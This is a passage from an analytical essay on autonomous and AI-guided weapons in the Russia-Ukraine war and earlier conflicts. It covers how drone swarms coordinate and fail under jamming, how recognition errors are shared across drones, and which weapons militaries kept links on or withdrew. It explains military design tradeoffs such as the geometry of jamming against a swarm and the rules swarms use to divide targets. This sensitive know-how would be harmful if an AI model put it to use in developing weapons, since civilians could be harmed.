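Supporters of autonomy reply that developers can retrain the software as conditions change, and there is good evidence that retraining works. Stein and colleagues used image-generating AI to paint camouflage onto existing photographs, then retrained their software on the results. On real photographs of camouflaged vehicles, the software's score for finding and naming them, out of 100, rose by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for nets. It rose by only 4.4 points for multi-spectral covers, even after the researchers adapted the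 image generator with 14 pairs of example pictures.

The software itself never trained on real photographs of camouflaged vehicles, so a developer who learned of a new kind of net would not have to wait for thousands of photographs of it. The test used 303 photographs, mostly close-ups taken from the ground, so the gains might be smaller for images taken from the air.

Retraining depends on somebody noticing the change first, which is harder when the weapons send nothing back. Piloted drones can supply some of the missing information. Beskrestnov believes that Russia used the V2U to train the neural network it later put on the Molniya. If operators did fly some V2Us by hand, their video would have been good training material. An army could likewise keep links to part of its fleet and collect pictures for the weapons that have none.

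Every update also produces a version of the software that nobody has tested. Shaya's result on incomplete libraries shows that new pictures of some vehicles can make a program worse at recognising others. If an army updated the software weekly and ran 300 new trials each time to support a claimed failure rate below 1%, it would need 15,600 trials a year. Reusing the same recorded scenes every week would catch old mistakes that returned but would not reveal new ones.

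Narrow use is the stronger of the reply's two points. The Institute for the Study of War observes that machine learning is easier to put on drones when the task is specific and predictable, such as homing on a target that software has already locked onto. A drone that searches only for tracked armour, on one stretch of open steppe in one season, meets far fewer unexpected conditions than one that searches for "vehicles" along the whole front. It also needs far fewer trials, because most of the 240 combinations no longer apply. Terminal guidance is narrower still, because a person has just judged the scene in that day's conditions.

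A designer can partly limit the weapon to the conditions it was tested in by making it abort when it is too dark, when snow covers the ground, or when the image differs too much from its training images. The last check is the hardest to set. If it is strict, crews will press for a looser one, especially in unfamiliar places, where the weapon aborts most often and its software is least reliable.

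## Swarms without outside control

A swarm is harder than a single weapon to keep within the conditions its developers have tested, because drones that coordinate with one another can do things that none of them does alone.

In a swarm, drones exchange information, redistribute targets after losses and change their behaviour as a group. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) describes a hundred drones that take off together and fly pre-programmed routes as a large salvo rather than a swarm. Some groups fall between the two and follow a synchronised plan without communicating. Their attack can look like a swarm from the ground, but people coordinated it before launch.

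### How a swarm coordinates

A swarm doesn't need a leader, because each drone follows the same rules and responds to what its neighbours are doing. To fly as a flock, for example, each drone might keep at least 20 metres from the nearest one, turn towards the average heading of those around it, and stay close to the middle of the group. EurAsian Times (2026) compares the software that prevents collisions in a swarm to the behaviour of a flock of birds.

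To divide targets among themselves, the drones might follow a rule such as "attack the best match that no other drone has claimed". A drone that finds a truck announces its claim by radio, and the others look for another target. If that drone crashes, its claim lapses and another drone can claim the truck.

Researchers call the result emergent behaviour. It comes from the interaction between the drones, so nobody can find it by reading the rules for one drone or watching a single drone fly.

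### What tests of a single drone miss

Suppose a drone's software scores objects from 0 to 100 by how closely they resemble an army truck, and the drone may attack anything above 60. A test range holds three army trucks, which score about 90, and a farm lorry, which scores 65. Testers fly one drone over the range 300 times, and it attacks an army truck every time. The army then sends four drones together. Three of them claim the army trucks, so the fourth attacks the farm lorry.

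Flocking can spread a fault in a similar way. Ten drones are flying north, and once a second each turns to the average heading of all ten. One drone's steering then fails, and it flies east whatever the others do. After seven seconds the other nine have turned more than halfway towards east, and after 30 seconds they are within four degrees of it. Each of the nine would have flown straight if tested alone.

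Ukrainian drones running software from the company Swarmer at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network, a Ukrainian officer said, according to a Wall Street Journal report of September 2025 carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. If every drone sends a report to every other, three drones send six messages per round, eight send 56 and 25 send 600. A single drone sends none, so testing one alone would not reveal the problem.

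### When jamming splits the group

A swarm may not need a link to an operator, but its members need links with one another. These links are easier to protect from jamming because they are shorter. If two drones are 100 metres apart and a jammer as powerful as their transmitters is two kilometres away, each drone receives its neighbour's signal 400 times more strongly than the jamming. That advantage falls to four to one if the drones come within 200 metres of the jammer, or if they stay two kilometres from it but spread out to a kilometre apart.

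In a mesh network, each drone relays messages for the others, so two drones out of range of each other can communicate through a third. Moroziuk (2026), in *Very difficult to defeat*, reports that Russia uses mesh networks in the long-range drones it sends against Kyiv. A mesh network alone does not make these drones a swarm, and in August 2026 Militarnyi found no public evidence that Russia's massed Shahed drones redistribute targets among themselves in flight.

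If jamming cuts every connection between two parts of a swarm, each part may carry on as if it were the whole swarm. Suppose eight drones are attacking eight trucks, starting with the best matches. While the drones are all in contact, they attack one truck each. If they split into two groups of four that can all see the same trucks, both groups attack the four best matches, so two drones hit each of those trucks and the other four trucks escape.

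A drone also can't determine whether a silent neighbour has crashed or is merely out of contact. If the software reassigns the neighbour's target at once, two drones may attack it. If it waits, the target may get away. The designer has to choose between these risks before launch.

Bystanders face more danger when the two parts of a split swarm have different information. Suppose an operator learns that a bus full of evacuees has entered the area, but can reach only one half of the swarm. That half leaves, while the other keeps searching under the old instructions. In an intact mesh, an abort order that reaches any one drone can spread to all of them. A connected swarm may therefore be easier to call off than the same number of separate drones, as long as its designers have included such an order.

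### One mistake by twenty drones

If each of twenty drones has a 5% chance of mistaking a bus for an army truck, an average of one drone per attack will make the mistake. The number in a particular attack depends on whether the drones' errors are independent.

If the drones run the same software and see the same scene, they may all be right or all be wrong. The table compares this case with independent errors.

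| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of drones that err | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none errs | 36% | 95% |
| Chance that one to four err | 64% | 0% |
| Chance that five or more err | 0.3% | 5% |
| Chance that all twenty err | About 1 in 10^26 | 5% |

An attack with shared errors more often has no errors at all, but when one occurs, all twenty drones attack the bus. A test that reported only the average error rate would not distinguish shared errors from independent ones.

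Real drones would probably fall somewhere in between, since they approach from different angles. But if even one percentage point of each drone's 5% error rate comes from a cause that affects them all, such as snow on the roof of the bus, all twenty will err together at least 1% of the time.

Letting the drones vote before they attack helps only if their errors are mostly independent. If the errors are fully independent, the chance that at least 11 of the twenty drones are wrong is about one in two billion, but if the drones all make the same errors, it is still 5%, the same as for a single drone.

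Communication can also spread one drone's error to others. Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, says in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) that linked drones can exchange targets and choose a suitable payload for each. If a reconnaissance drone mislabels a farm building as a bunker and shares that target, the bombers receive the same wrong label. A second check before release would cut a 5% error rate to 0.25% if the two checks were independent, but the rate would stay close to 5% if both drones used the same software and had a similar view.

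### The attack near Bakhmut

The best-known reported attack by a group of drones without outside control is a mid-2024 test in which ten quadcopters reportedly killed two Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. New Scientist and Ars Technica covered it in June 2026. The account comes from the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who described the drones' "Terminator mode" at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

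The published accounts do not establish that the ten drones were a swarm. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) calls them a "small swarm", and Castellanos-Jankiewicz also uses the word "swarm", but neither describes the drones exchanging messages or dividing up targets. Kokhanovskyy said there was "no connection to the drone at all", but he was describing what the crew could see and control, so the drones might still have had radio links with one another. Even so, ten drones flying independently could have done everything described, so "salvo" is the safer term. The same caution applies to the drones over Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, which flew as a group but transmitted nothing.

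If a log showed that one drone left a target because another had already claimed it, that would settle whether the ten drones coordinated. If they flew separately, the attack is evidence about autonomous targeting but not about emergent behaviour. They could still have shared an error, since they presumably ran the same software.

Tom's Hardware reports that the attack was a one-off test, and that one academic inferred from this that armies fight better with people in the loop. That inference is a guess, because Ukraine could also have stopped for legal or political reasons, or continued without announcing it.

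### Swarm software in combat

Coordination is much better documented in Ukrainian missions that use Swarmer's software. To Vima reports that Ukrainian forces first used it around the autumn of 2024 to lay mines, and later to attack soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. The officer who described the overloaded network said his unit had used it more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. Other units had used it with up to eight, and the company had tested it with 25. A mission took three people (a planner, a navigator and a drone operator) instead of nine.

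Other reported totals are much larger. Kupriienko told Defense One in 2025 that users had carried out more than 70,000 operations with the software. Fink and Westlake (2026), who say they develop such systems themselves, put the total in *NATO Drones* at over 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. Neither source gives the number of drones per mission, so these totals do not show how often drones worked as a group.

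The sources also differ on what the operator decides. Fink and Westlake describe an operator who looks at the drones' pictures, confirms the target and makes the final decision. In the officer's account, the operator gives the drones a zone and a command to engage when they spot an enemy position. It is unclear whether the operator sees the position before giving that command. If jamming cuts the link, the drones can still carry out an order given in advance, but an operator who has to see the target first can no longer give the order. Under the US definitions, a swarm acting on an advance order would probably be an autonomous weapon, while one whose operator confirms the target would probably be semi-autonomous.

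Bob Tollast, a researcher at RUSI, told the Journal that these missions fall short of a full swarm, which might consist of hundreds of drones reacting together. He said that even a little autonomous teamwork would be impressive. Militarnyi likewise finds that neither Ukraine nor Russia has used real swarms at scale.

Many of the most numerous AI-guided drones don't seem to coordinate. Axe (2026), in *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone*, reports that one Ukrainian corps was launching so many Hornets that they occasionally crossed paths as they hunted for supply trucks. Without coordination, two of them could pick the same truck. RBC-Ukraine described a June 2026 trial in which a V-BAT reconnaissance drone relayed communications to Hornets and sent them mission data. This would help with the problem, but it depends on a communication link that an enemy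 could jam.

### Military trials

Trials have involved far larger groups than combat has:

- In 2016 the United States launched more than 100 small drones from three fighter jets. To Vima quotes the Defense Department's claim that they showed "collective decision-making" and could adapt their formation.
- In October 2024 seven Ukrainian manufacturers demonstrated swarm systems in trials held with the defence ministry, according to Khomenko, in *Ukraine Showcases Advanced Drone Swarm Technology, Video*.
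- In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a test by the National University of Defence Technology in which one soldier could control more than 200 drones, according to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026). A researcher said the drones could still plan their paths and search an area together under interference, DroneXL (2026) reports.
- Later in 2026 engineers from a Chinese state company, CETC, said that one person could control 96 drones. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) quotes their claim that with "zero signal" the drones "still know how to complete the mission together".

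The Chinese claims come from the developers and state television, and these reports give no failure rates. They also leave "zero signal" ambiguous. If it means no signal from the operator, the drones could still coordinate by radio. If it means no radio at all, they would have to watch one another through their cameras or follow a plan made before launch, which would make them less of a swarm. DroneXL (2026) took seriously the intention behind a Chinese university's paper on a swarm that keeps working under jamming, but doubted that the software would perform as described in a real battle, with broken sensors.

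### Simple rules and bounded tasks

Supporters of swarms can reply that designers choose how unpredictable a group is. The flock that followed a faulty drone east had a bad rule, and a small change would have limited the effect of the fault. If each drone gave equal weight to its own planned course and the average heading, the nine working drones would settle about eight degrees off course instead of turning all the way. Over ten kilometres they would drift about 1.4 kilometres. That is still a serious error over a town, but the designer can calculate it in advance and set a boundary that allows for it.

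Designers can also reduce the need for communication by assigning each drone its own strip of ground from the start. Two drones then can't go after the same truck if the network splits, provided each drone can determine its own position. But if a drone crashes, no other drone covers its strip.

Simple rules make testing more manageable too. Eight drones have 28 possible links between pairs, and jamming might cut or spare each one, which gives about 268 million combinations. But if the drones are identical and relay one another's messages, the number that remain in touch with one another matters most. Eight drones can divide into groups of different sizes in only 22 ways, counting the case where they all stay together. At 300 trials for each, testers would need 6,600 in total. For three drones they would need 900, and for 25 nearly 590,000. These are minimum figures because the drones' positions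 also matter, but they suggest that small swarms like the ones Ukraine uses are easier to test.

Ukraine's cargo drones show how a bounded task can work. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes software that calculates routes for a whole group and prevents collisions after an operator marks an area on a map. The drones fly to the area without GPS, and the operator takes manual control of each one only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, which is good evidence that the method is useful, but the ministry does not report how often drones collided or went astray. The system also relies on secure communications, and a person handles the delivery itself. A cargo drone that goes astray may lose its supplies, which is less serious than an attack drone killing someone by mistake.

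Air defence may be another suitable task, because a swarm of interceptors over a battlefield is less likely to encounter civilians than one searching a road. Ukraine's defence innovation cluster, Brave1, wants swarms to complete interceptions autonomously while people oversee targeting, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s $1,200 drone is getting an upgrade*.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz is less optimistic. He argues that machine-learning systems can exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee, so nobody can fully predict what they will do. He adds that the laws of war treat each attack as the result of a distinct decision, whereas an attack by a swarm arises from the interaction of many sensors and platforms. The first objection is strongest against swarms that learn their tactics by trial and error, and weaker against those that follow a few handwritten rules for spacing and sharing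 targets. But even these swarms usually recognise targets with trained software. The second objection applies to both kinds. If a drone attacks a farm lorry because three others have claimed the trucks, no single drone's decision explains the attack.

Better coordination rules also don't remove shared recognition errors. An army could limit the damage by launching twenty drones in four groups of five and checking the results of each group before sending the next. If the first five all attacked a bus, the other fifteen would stay on the ground. But someone would have to see the mistake before the next launch, probably through a piloted drone with a working link, and the enemy's trucks would have longer to get away.

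## What militaries have chosen in practice

Armed forces rarely explain in public how they weigh control against reach, but the weapons they buy, reject and withdraw give some indication. In the 1980s the US Navy fielded a missile that searched for ships by itself, then withdrew it 12 years later. An Israeli company sells one drone that attacks radars without an operator and a similar one that an operator supervises throughout. Russia and Ukraine now face the same choice at war, with far cheaper weapons.

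### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile entered service in 1982. It could fly beyond the range of the launching ship's sensors, so the Navy needed another way to find targets. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020) describes a network that combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and direction-finders and sent them to the ship, usually within an hour. But nobody could update the missile in flight. The Soviet navy used aircraft to spot targets and pass corrections to its missiles. American submarines could not use that method because they depended on staying hidden.

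Tomahawks fly at up to 560 miles per hour, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, so the missile needed about half an hour to cover its effective range of 250 nautical miles (463 kilometres). In that time a warship travelling at 30 knots can move about 28 kilometres. If the report of its position was already an hour old at launch, the ship could be 83 kilometres from the reported position when the missile arrived, and the area to search would be nine times as large. The missile therefore flew a search pattern on arrival and tried to detect the intended target's radar, so that it would not attack the first ship it found.

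Results in at least one simulation were poor. Of 139 missiles fired, 17 (12%) hit the intended target, while the Navy had wanted 90% to do so. Another 53 hit other enemy ships. Eight hit neutral ships, or about one in ten of the missiles that hit anything.

Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* quotes Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on the missile, calling it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire." It could not reliably tell a warship from a merchant ship. The risk of hitting a merchant ship might have been acceptable in an all-out war with the Soviet Union, but in any lesser conflict a captain was unlikely to get permission to fire. McGrath also disliked wasting an expensive missile on empty sea. When asked what he would most want in a future weapon, he said "You've got to talk to the missile" and chose a data link over autonomy.

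The Navy retired the anti-ship Tomahawk in 1994. McGrath's view is that the missing communication link was a large part of the problem, but the end of the Cold War could explain the retirement instead, because it removed the enemy fleet the missile was built to sink. In 2016, according to CSIS, the Navy asked for $434 million to modify 245 land-attack Tomahawks to hit ships again. The newest Tomahawks had a two-way satellite link by then, which supports McGrath's view, although China had also built a powerful navy.

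American forces remained interested in missiles that can act alone. *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff, 2014) describes a 2013 test off southern California in which a B-1 bomber launched an experimental missile. The missile broke off contact with its operators halfway to the target, selected one of three ships, an unmanned freighter, and struck it.

The Navy was more comfortable with CAPTOR, a mine it introduced in 1979. CAPTOR was anchored in deep water and released a homing torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine, with no further human involvement. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, rates the risk of an unintended attack as extremely low. No civilians travel at that depth, the mine did not attack surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew which areas to avoid. CAPTOR remained in service through the 1980s and 1990s.

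### Harpy and Harop

The Israeli Harpy flies over an area and dives onto any enemy radar that it detects transmitting. *Army of None* compares it with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, so the crew launching it must already know roughly where a radar is. Harpy can stay up for more than two and a half hours, so its users can launch it without knowing about any particular radar, and it chooses one itself.

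Harop, a later weapon from the same maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), carries a camera and a communication link. In its brochure, IAI (2025) advertises "man-in-the-loop attack, avoiding collateral damage" and says a remote operator can abort the mission. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022) explains that after an abort the operator can use the same drone against another target during a flight of up to nine hours. The ability to abort is most useful in cities and counter-terrorism operations, where bystanders are most likely to be present.

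According to The Aviationist, Harpy can also break off an attack if the target no longer meets the conditions. Because Harpy homes in on radar signals, this may mean only that it breaks off when the radar switches off. That would not protect a repair crew who had just arrived at a radar that was still transmitting.

Harop did not replace Harpy. Drone Wars' *Small drones, big problem* (2023) lists a new-generation Harpy among four models that IAI was still promoting. The company evidently expected some customers to want a weapon that hunts radars without an operator and others to want an operator in charge. The difference in targets probably explains much of this. A radar can be identified by its transmissions, and few civilian objects emit a similar signal. Harop attacks many kinds of target, including moving ones, and a camera image of a vehicle is much harder to interpret than a radar signal.

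But IAI has also put a link on a weapon that hunts radars. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* reports that this smaller model can home in on a radar's emissions while giving its operator control "up to the last moment". A link can therefore still be useful against easily recognised targets, even though going without one is less risky against them.

IAI claims in its brochure that Harop is immune to jamming of satellite navigation. That would keep the drone on course, but the operator's ability to abort depends on a separate signal, the communication link to the drone.

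### American weapons that could do more alone

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed LOCAAS, a small weapon that searched for vehicles. According to Work, its targets were mobile missile launchers, which hid and moved between shots, but *Army of None* says they were tanks. LOCAAS could fly about 110 kilometres and then search 160 square kilometres, 40 times the area of the two-kilometre square in the earlier examples.

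The weapon passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Work, senior officials worried about unintended attacks, especially if the search area or flight time grew. The Pentagon chose not to add a data link, which could have addressed that worry but would have raised the cost and given an enemy something to attack.

More recent American loitering munitions do have links, and their users leave much of the autonomy unused. Just Security reports that operators largely piloted the earlier Switchblade 600s, giving up control only in the final dive. Anduril describes the operator of its Altius drones as supervising "on the loop", able to step in if something goes wrong, but in the field the operator has reportedly had to approve each attack. Just Security reads the US directive to mean that American forces do not currently have authority to deploy fully autonomous offensive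 weapons, and it knows of no report that they have done so. The Pentagon has not said so directly.

This restraint may reflect doubts about the software as much as concern for civilians, and it would be easy to reverse. The anti-ship Tomahawk had no link, so the Navy could only choose whether to fire it. An army whose drones can search on their own can allow them to do so by changing an order or a setting. An article on the ICRC's law blog (2023) warns that without binding rules, forces under pressure may start to use such unused capabilities.

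### Russia and Ukraine

In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine used autonomy as a backup in case its drones lost their communication link while attacking airfields deep inside Russia. The drones could continue without a signal, and their onboard vision could identify and rank targets. Pilots still selected the final targets, even though bombers parked on a military airfield are among the easiest targets to recognise and few civilians are nearby.

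Russia went further with the V2U, which it first deployed in February 2025, according to Just Security. The V2U has reportedly struck petrol stations in Kharkiv, a city full of civilians, so its targets and surroundings are unlike Harpy's. It is unclear how long operators are out of contact with it, because some V2Us may have a link and others may not. Russia has not publicly explained why it chose this design.

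The Molniya drones that Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, which is clearer evidence that they operated without a communication link. Meduza reports that Russia launched them in waves and, according to Ukraine, had been testing autonomous drones against the city since May 2026. Testing weapons that nobody can stop in a city suggests indifference to the people who live there.

Ukraine has run its own tests in Russian-occupied Crimea. Shortly after President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him as defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov told Kramer (2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*) that Ukraine had carried out strikes there with a drone that chose its own targets with no radio connection to a pilot, but that nobody was mass-producing it. He wanted machines to do the fighting wherever possible because "that is how we preserve the lives of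 our soldiers."

Fedorov did not say what the drones attacked, so it is hard to judge the danger to bystanders. Ukraine's wider campaign in Crimea targeted supplies and fuel transport, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 16, 2026* (2026). If the test drones attacked fuel lorries, military targets would have been difficult to recognise, because a lorry supplying a garrison looks much like one supplying a petrol station. If they attacked radars or warships, the risk to bystanders would have been much lower. Meduza had found no reports of deaths from these attacks by late August, but outsiders have little access to the peninsula.

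A reported Ukrainian plan to attack Moscow's airports would have gone much further. Thomas (2026), in *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports*, relays an account in The Atlantic based on two anonymous sources. They said the drones could identify targets despite jamming and were meant to ground flights and put pressure on people close to the Kremlin. Preparations reportedly stopped in July 2026. A Ukrainian presidential official denied that the project existed, so the account is weak evidence of what Ukraine was willing to do.

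These weapons get more attention than their numbers warrant. Meduza reports that the Russian and Ukrainian armies have so far used machine vision at scale only at the end of an attack, after an operator has picked the target. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use an "autonomous drone" called the Lupynis-10-TFL-1. Its name suggests that it carries the TFL-1 module, which takes over only for the last few hundred metres. Most AI-guided drones in this war therefore seem to be out of contact for only seconds.

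### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth cited Ukraine's ability to adapt quickly and wanted to bring the people who use drones closer to the engineers who build them.

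The command is still being organised. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to start work. The memo says the command's mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to focus on "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy weapons that cost more than one's own.

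Despite its name, the command does not yet show that the United States has chosen to give up communication links. An unmanned weapon can have a pilot in constant contact. Vincent's reports give speed and cost as the reasons and don't mention jamming. The choice will become clear when the command decides what its drones may do after losing contact, and when the Pentagon finishes revising its directive. Just Security mentions one project to watch, Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

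### The pattern across the cases

One plausible hypothesis is that armed forces give up the communication link when jamming is heavy, targets are distinctive and bystanders are few. The table lists the cases except the new command, which has no weapons yet, and the disputed plan for Moscow. Its assessments of civilian presence are rough.

| Weapon and outcome | Threat to the link | Target | Civilians nearby | Time out of contact | Stated reason |
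|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship Tomahawk: fielded without a link, then withdrawn | No means of updating it at long range | Soviet warships | Merchant ships | About 30 minutes, plus any search | Distant ships were too hard to identify and target |
| CAPTOR: fielded without operator control | Deep water blocks radio | Submarines | Almost none | From activation onwards | Low risk of hitting anything else |
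| LOCAAS: never fielded | Enemy attack on any link added | Missile launchers or tanks | Likely on roads | Whole flight | Risk of unintended attacks |
| Harpy: attacks without an operator | Enemy air defences | Radars | Usually few | Up to about 2.5 hours | Can find radars not located in advance |
| Harop: link kept | Jamming | Many kinds, including moving targets | Likely in cities | None while the link works | Avoiding collateral damage |
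| Switchblade 600: pilot until the final dive | Jamming | Targets an operator has selected | Varies | Seconds | None reported |
| Altius: operator approves attacks | Jamming | Many kinds | Varies | None before approval | None reported |
| Spiderweb: link kept, with autonomy as a fallback | Jamming | Aircraft on airfields | Few | After any loss of signal | None reported |
| V2U: can attack without an operator | Heavy jamming | Varied, reportedly including petrol stations | Many in Kharkiv | Up to the whole flight | None |
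| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia: no antenna | Heavy jamming | A petrol station | Many | Whole flight | None |
| Crimea tests: no radio link | Probably jamming | Undisclosed | Unknown | Whole flight | Saving soldiers' lives |

Militaries consider weapons without links when a link is unavailable or too expensive. Jamming is now the most common cause, but not the only one. The Tomahawk lacked a link because the Navy had no practical way to update it at such long range, and the CAPTOR mine lacked one because radio barely penetrates deep water.

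The other two conditions, distinctive targets and few civilians nearby, fit militaries' choices better. CAPTOR and Harpy met both and their users accepted them, while the Pentagon rejected LOCAAS, which had targets that were harder to identify and more bystanders. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) also finds that forces have tended to use autonomous functions in simpler surroundings, with uniform terrain and fewer objects to confuse with a target. The coalition campaigns against such weapons, so it has no reason to make past use look careful.

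Spiderweb and the Russian drones do not fit this pattern. Spiderweb met all the conditions for giving up the link, yet Ukraine kept its pilots. In cities, Russia used drones without links against targets surrounded by civilians. A likely reason is that danger to bystanders restrains only an attacker who wants to spare them, and an attacker who aims at a petrol station does not.

Loitering munitions are also now used in more difficult surroundings. Harpy was designed to attack radars, but later models attack a wide variety of objects, as well as people, including in populated areas, according to the ICRC blog article that warns about dormant abilities. Most of these models have an operator, so the trend doesn't contradict the pattern yet. But if jamming leads armies to remove the operator, they will be doing so in places where bystanders are a greater concern than they were for Harpy's designers.

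The stakes of the war may matter as much as the target. The United States made most of its cautious choices in peacetime or during limited wars. Russia and Ukraine have tested weapons without links in a war that Ukraine regards as a fight for survival. McGrath said that commanders might have accepted the anti-ship Tomahawk's mistakes in an all-out war. If he is right, peacetime restraint is a poor guide to what the same armed forces would do in a major war.

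Eleven cases cannot show which explanation is better, particularly since these are among the best known. Armies also reject weapons without announcing it, and some reported uses turn out to be doubtful, which is why the table omits the Kargu-2 drones in Libya. CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* notes that the UN panel gave no evidence that these drones had attacked autonomously. An engineer who worked on the weapon told the paper's author that it is not programmed to attack without human supervision.

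### Stated reasons and budgets

In public, governments and companies often give the reasons that make them look best. Work argues that cancelling LOCAAS shows American caution, and he wants other countries to trust American policy on autonomy. IAI stresses that Harop can spare bystanders, but Harop's camera and link also let customers attack targets that Harpy cannot, which may help IAI sell more drones. Fedorov spoke of saving soldiers' lives, and also said he might join a company working on an AI weapon like the one tested in Crimea if he moved to the private sector. Any of these reasons could still be sincere.

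Serhii Beskrestnov believes the V2U collected training images for the software later installed on the Molniya. If so, some of its flights were useful even when they hit nothing. Collecting those images may have been one reason Russia used the V2U, and an army with that aim would tolerate a high rate of failure.

Militaries preferred links largely because they wanted to hit more targets. A link let the Navy update a missile on a moving ship's position, inspect damage before firing again, and send a spare missile elsewhere. Protecting merchant ships was a by-product. Heavy jamming removes the targeting benefits, so an army that kept the link only for them has no reason to keep it. An army that also wants to protect bystanders would abandon the attack or look for a cable or a better radio.

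Falling prices weaken another source of restraint, the need to conserve weapons. McGrath wanted to know that a target was there before he fired because he worried about having enough missiles left to fight the next day. At the 12% success rate in the 1980s simulation, missiles costing $1 million each would cost about $8.2 million per hit on the intended target, while $1,000 drones would cost about $8,200. A commander would hardly notice losing seven such drones over empty fields. With thousands of them, commanders can launch on much weaker information, but a drone that finds no enemy may still hit someone else.
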